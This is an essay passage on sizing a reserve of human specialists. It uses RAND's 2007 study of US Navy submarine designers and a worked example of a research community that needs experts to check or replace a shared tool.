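Few organizations have tried to calculate how many experts to keep for a task they won't perform for years. The US Navy did so in 2005, when, for the first time since it began building nuclear submarines, it had no new one to design. It asked RAND, a research organization, how many designers the shipyards should keep until the next project, which it expected to begin in 2014 and last 15 years.

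Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* that keeping extra designers would cost less than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce. The cheapest option was to keep about 800 people at the Electric Boat shipyard or about 1,050 at the Newport News shipyard, including those with other design work in the meantime. RAND's full report estimates that keeping 800 people at Electric Boat would cost about $600 million before the project began, but would make the whole effort 10% cheaper. Keeping only the people needed for current work would make the new design take about three years longer.

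So 800 is the cheapest reserve, not the smallest one that could preserve the skills. When RAND varied its assumptions about how many workers left each year, how productive they were and how fast the shipyard could hire, the best number for Electric Boat ranged from 650 to 1,000.

A field should count its specialists separately for each skill, because a total can hide skills that few people have. At one Navy research centre, managers estimated that 170 people could preserve the ability to support submarine design, about half of the 349 they would need during a full project. They divided the 170 among 14 areas of work, with 48 people in hull forms and propulsion but only one person in each of two other areas. If each person had the hypothetical 80% chance of staying for five years, and the centre replaced nobody, it would have a 37% chance of losing everyone in at least one area.

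The designers also need something to do. RAND considered having them improve the existing submarine or draw up designs that nobody would build, but doubted that this would keep their skills as sharp as real work would. It preferred to start the next submarine in 2009 and spread the work over 20 years. This would require hardly any spare designers and cut Electric Boat's costs by another 17%. It would also bring risks, such as a design that was out of date before the first submarine went to sea.

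Britain let its submarine designers disperse after an earlier project. By 2005 its next submarine, the Astute, was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget, which RAND attributes largely to the loss of expertise. The American company Electric Boat sent people to help finish the design, so an American reserve of specialists partly made up for Britain's lack of one.

Most scientific tasks need far fewer people than a submarine does, but a field may still have to rebuild a skill quickly. Suppose the shared tool becomes permanently unavailable, so each of the 200 teams needs someone who can work without it. If every specialist can train two people in five years and nobody leaves, the 20 specialists become 60 after five years and 180 after ten. The community would have to start with 67 specialists to have 200 within five years.

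### Which number matters most

The minimum numbers for the example community differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Purpose | Main assumptions | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the skill alive for five years | 80% chance that each person stays, 1% risk of losing everyone | 3 |
| Catch nearly all errors in one important result | 30% catch rate, independent checks, under 1% missed | 13 |
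| Check every referred case once | 100 cases a week, four checks per specialist | 25 |
| Put a competent person in all 200 teams within five years | Each specialist trains two people | 67 |
| Catch nearly all errors in every referred case | 13 checks per case | 325 |

The same people can serve several purposes, so a community needs only as many specialists as the largest number that applies. The 20 specialists are enough to keep the skill alive and to examine one important result thoroughly, but too few for the other purposes in the table.

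For a skill that the field rarely needs, such as rebuilding an old instrument from its plans, the minimum is the number of specialists needed to keep the skill from dying out. For a statistics package that everyone uses in the same way, the community needs enough people to test each new version thoroughly, and 13 may be enough if they don't share a blind spot. Where AI gives each user a different output, as in literature reviews or custom analyses, the minimum depends mostly on the workload and rises with the number of outputs. If the field can't wait for a tool to be restored, it also has to consider how fast it could train people.

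The number of learners also limits how small the reserve can be. In Henrich's model, a moderately difficult skill declines unless at least 83 people are trying to learn it. If each specialist has an 80% chance of staying for five years, a reserve of 25 loses five people on average in that time. If one trainee in 50 becomes a specialist, the field has to train 250 people to replace them, well over 83. A reserve of three loses 0.6 people on average and needs about 30 trainees. Thirty trainees would maintain the number of specialists, but in the model each generation would be a little less skilled than the last. For a reserve this small, the shortage of learners may be more serious than the risk that all three specialists leave.

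A reserve of 325, by contrast, would lose 65 people every five years and need 3,250 trainees to replace them, more than three times the number of users in the whole community. A field that wants to check every doubtful result that thoroughly will have to make each check catch more errors or reduce the number of results that need a specialist.
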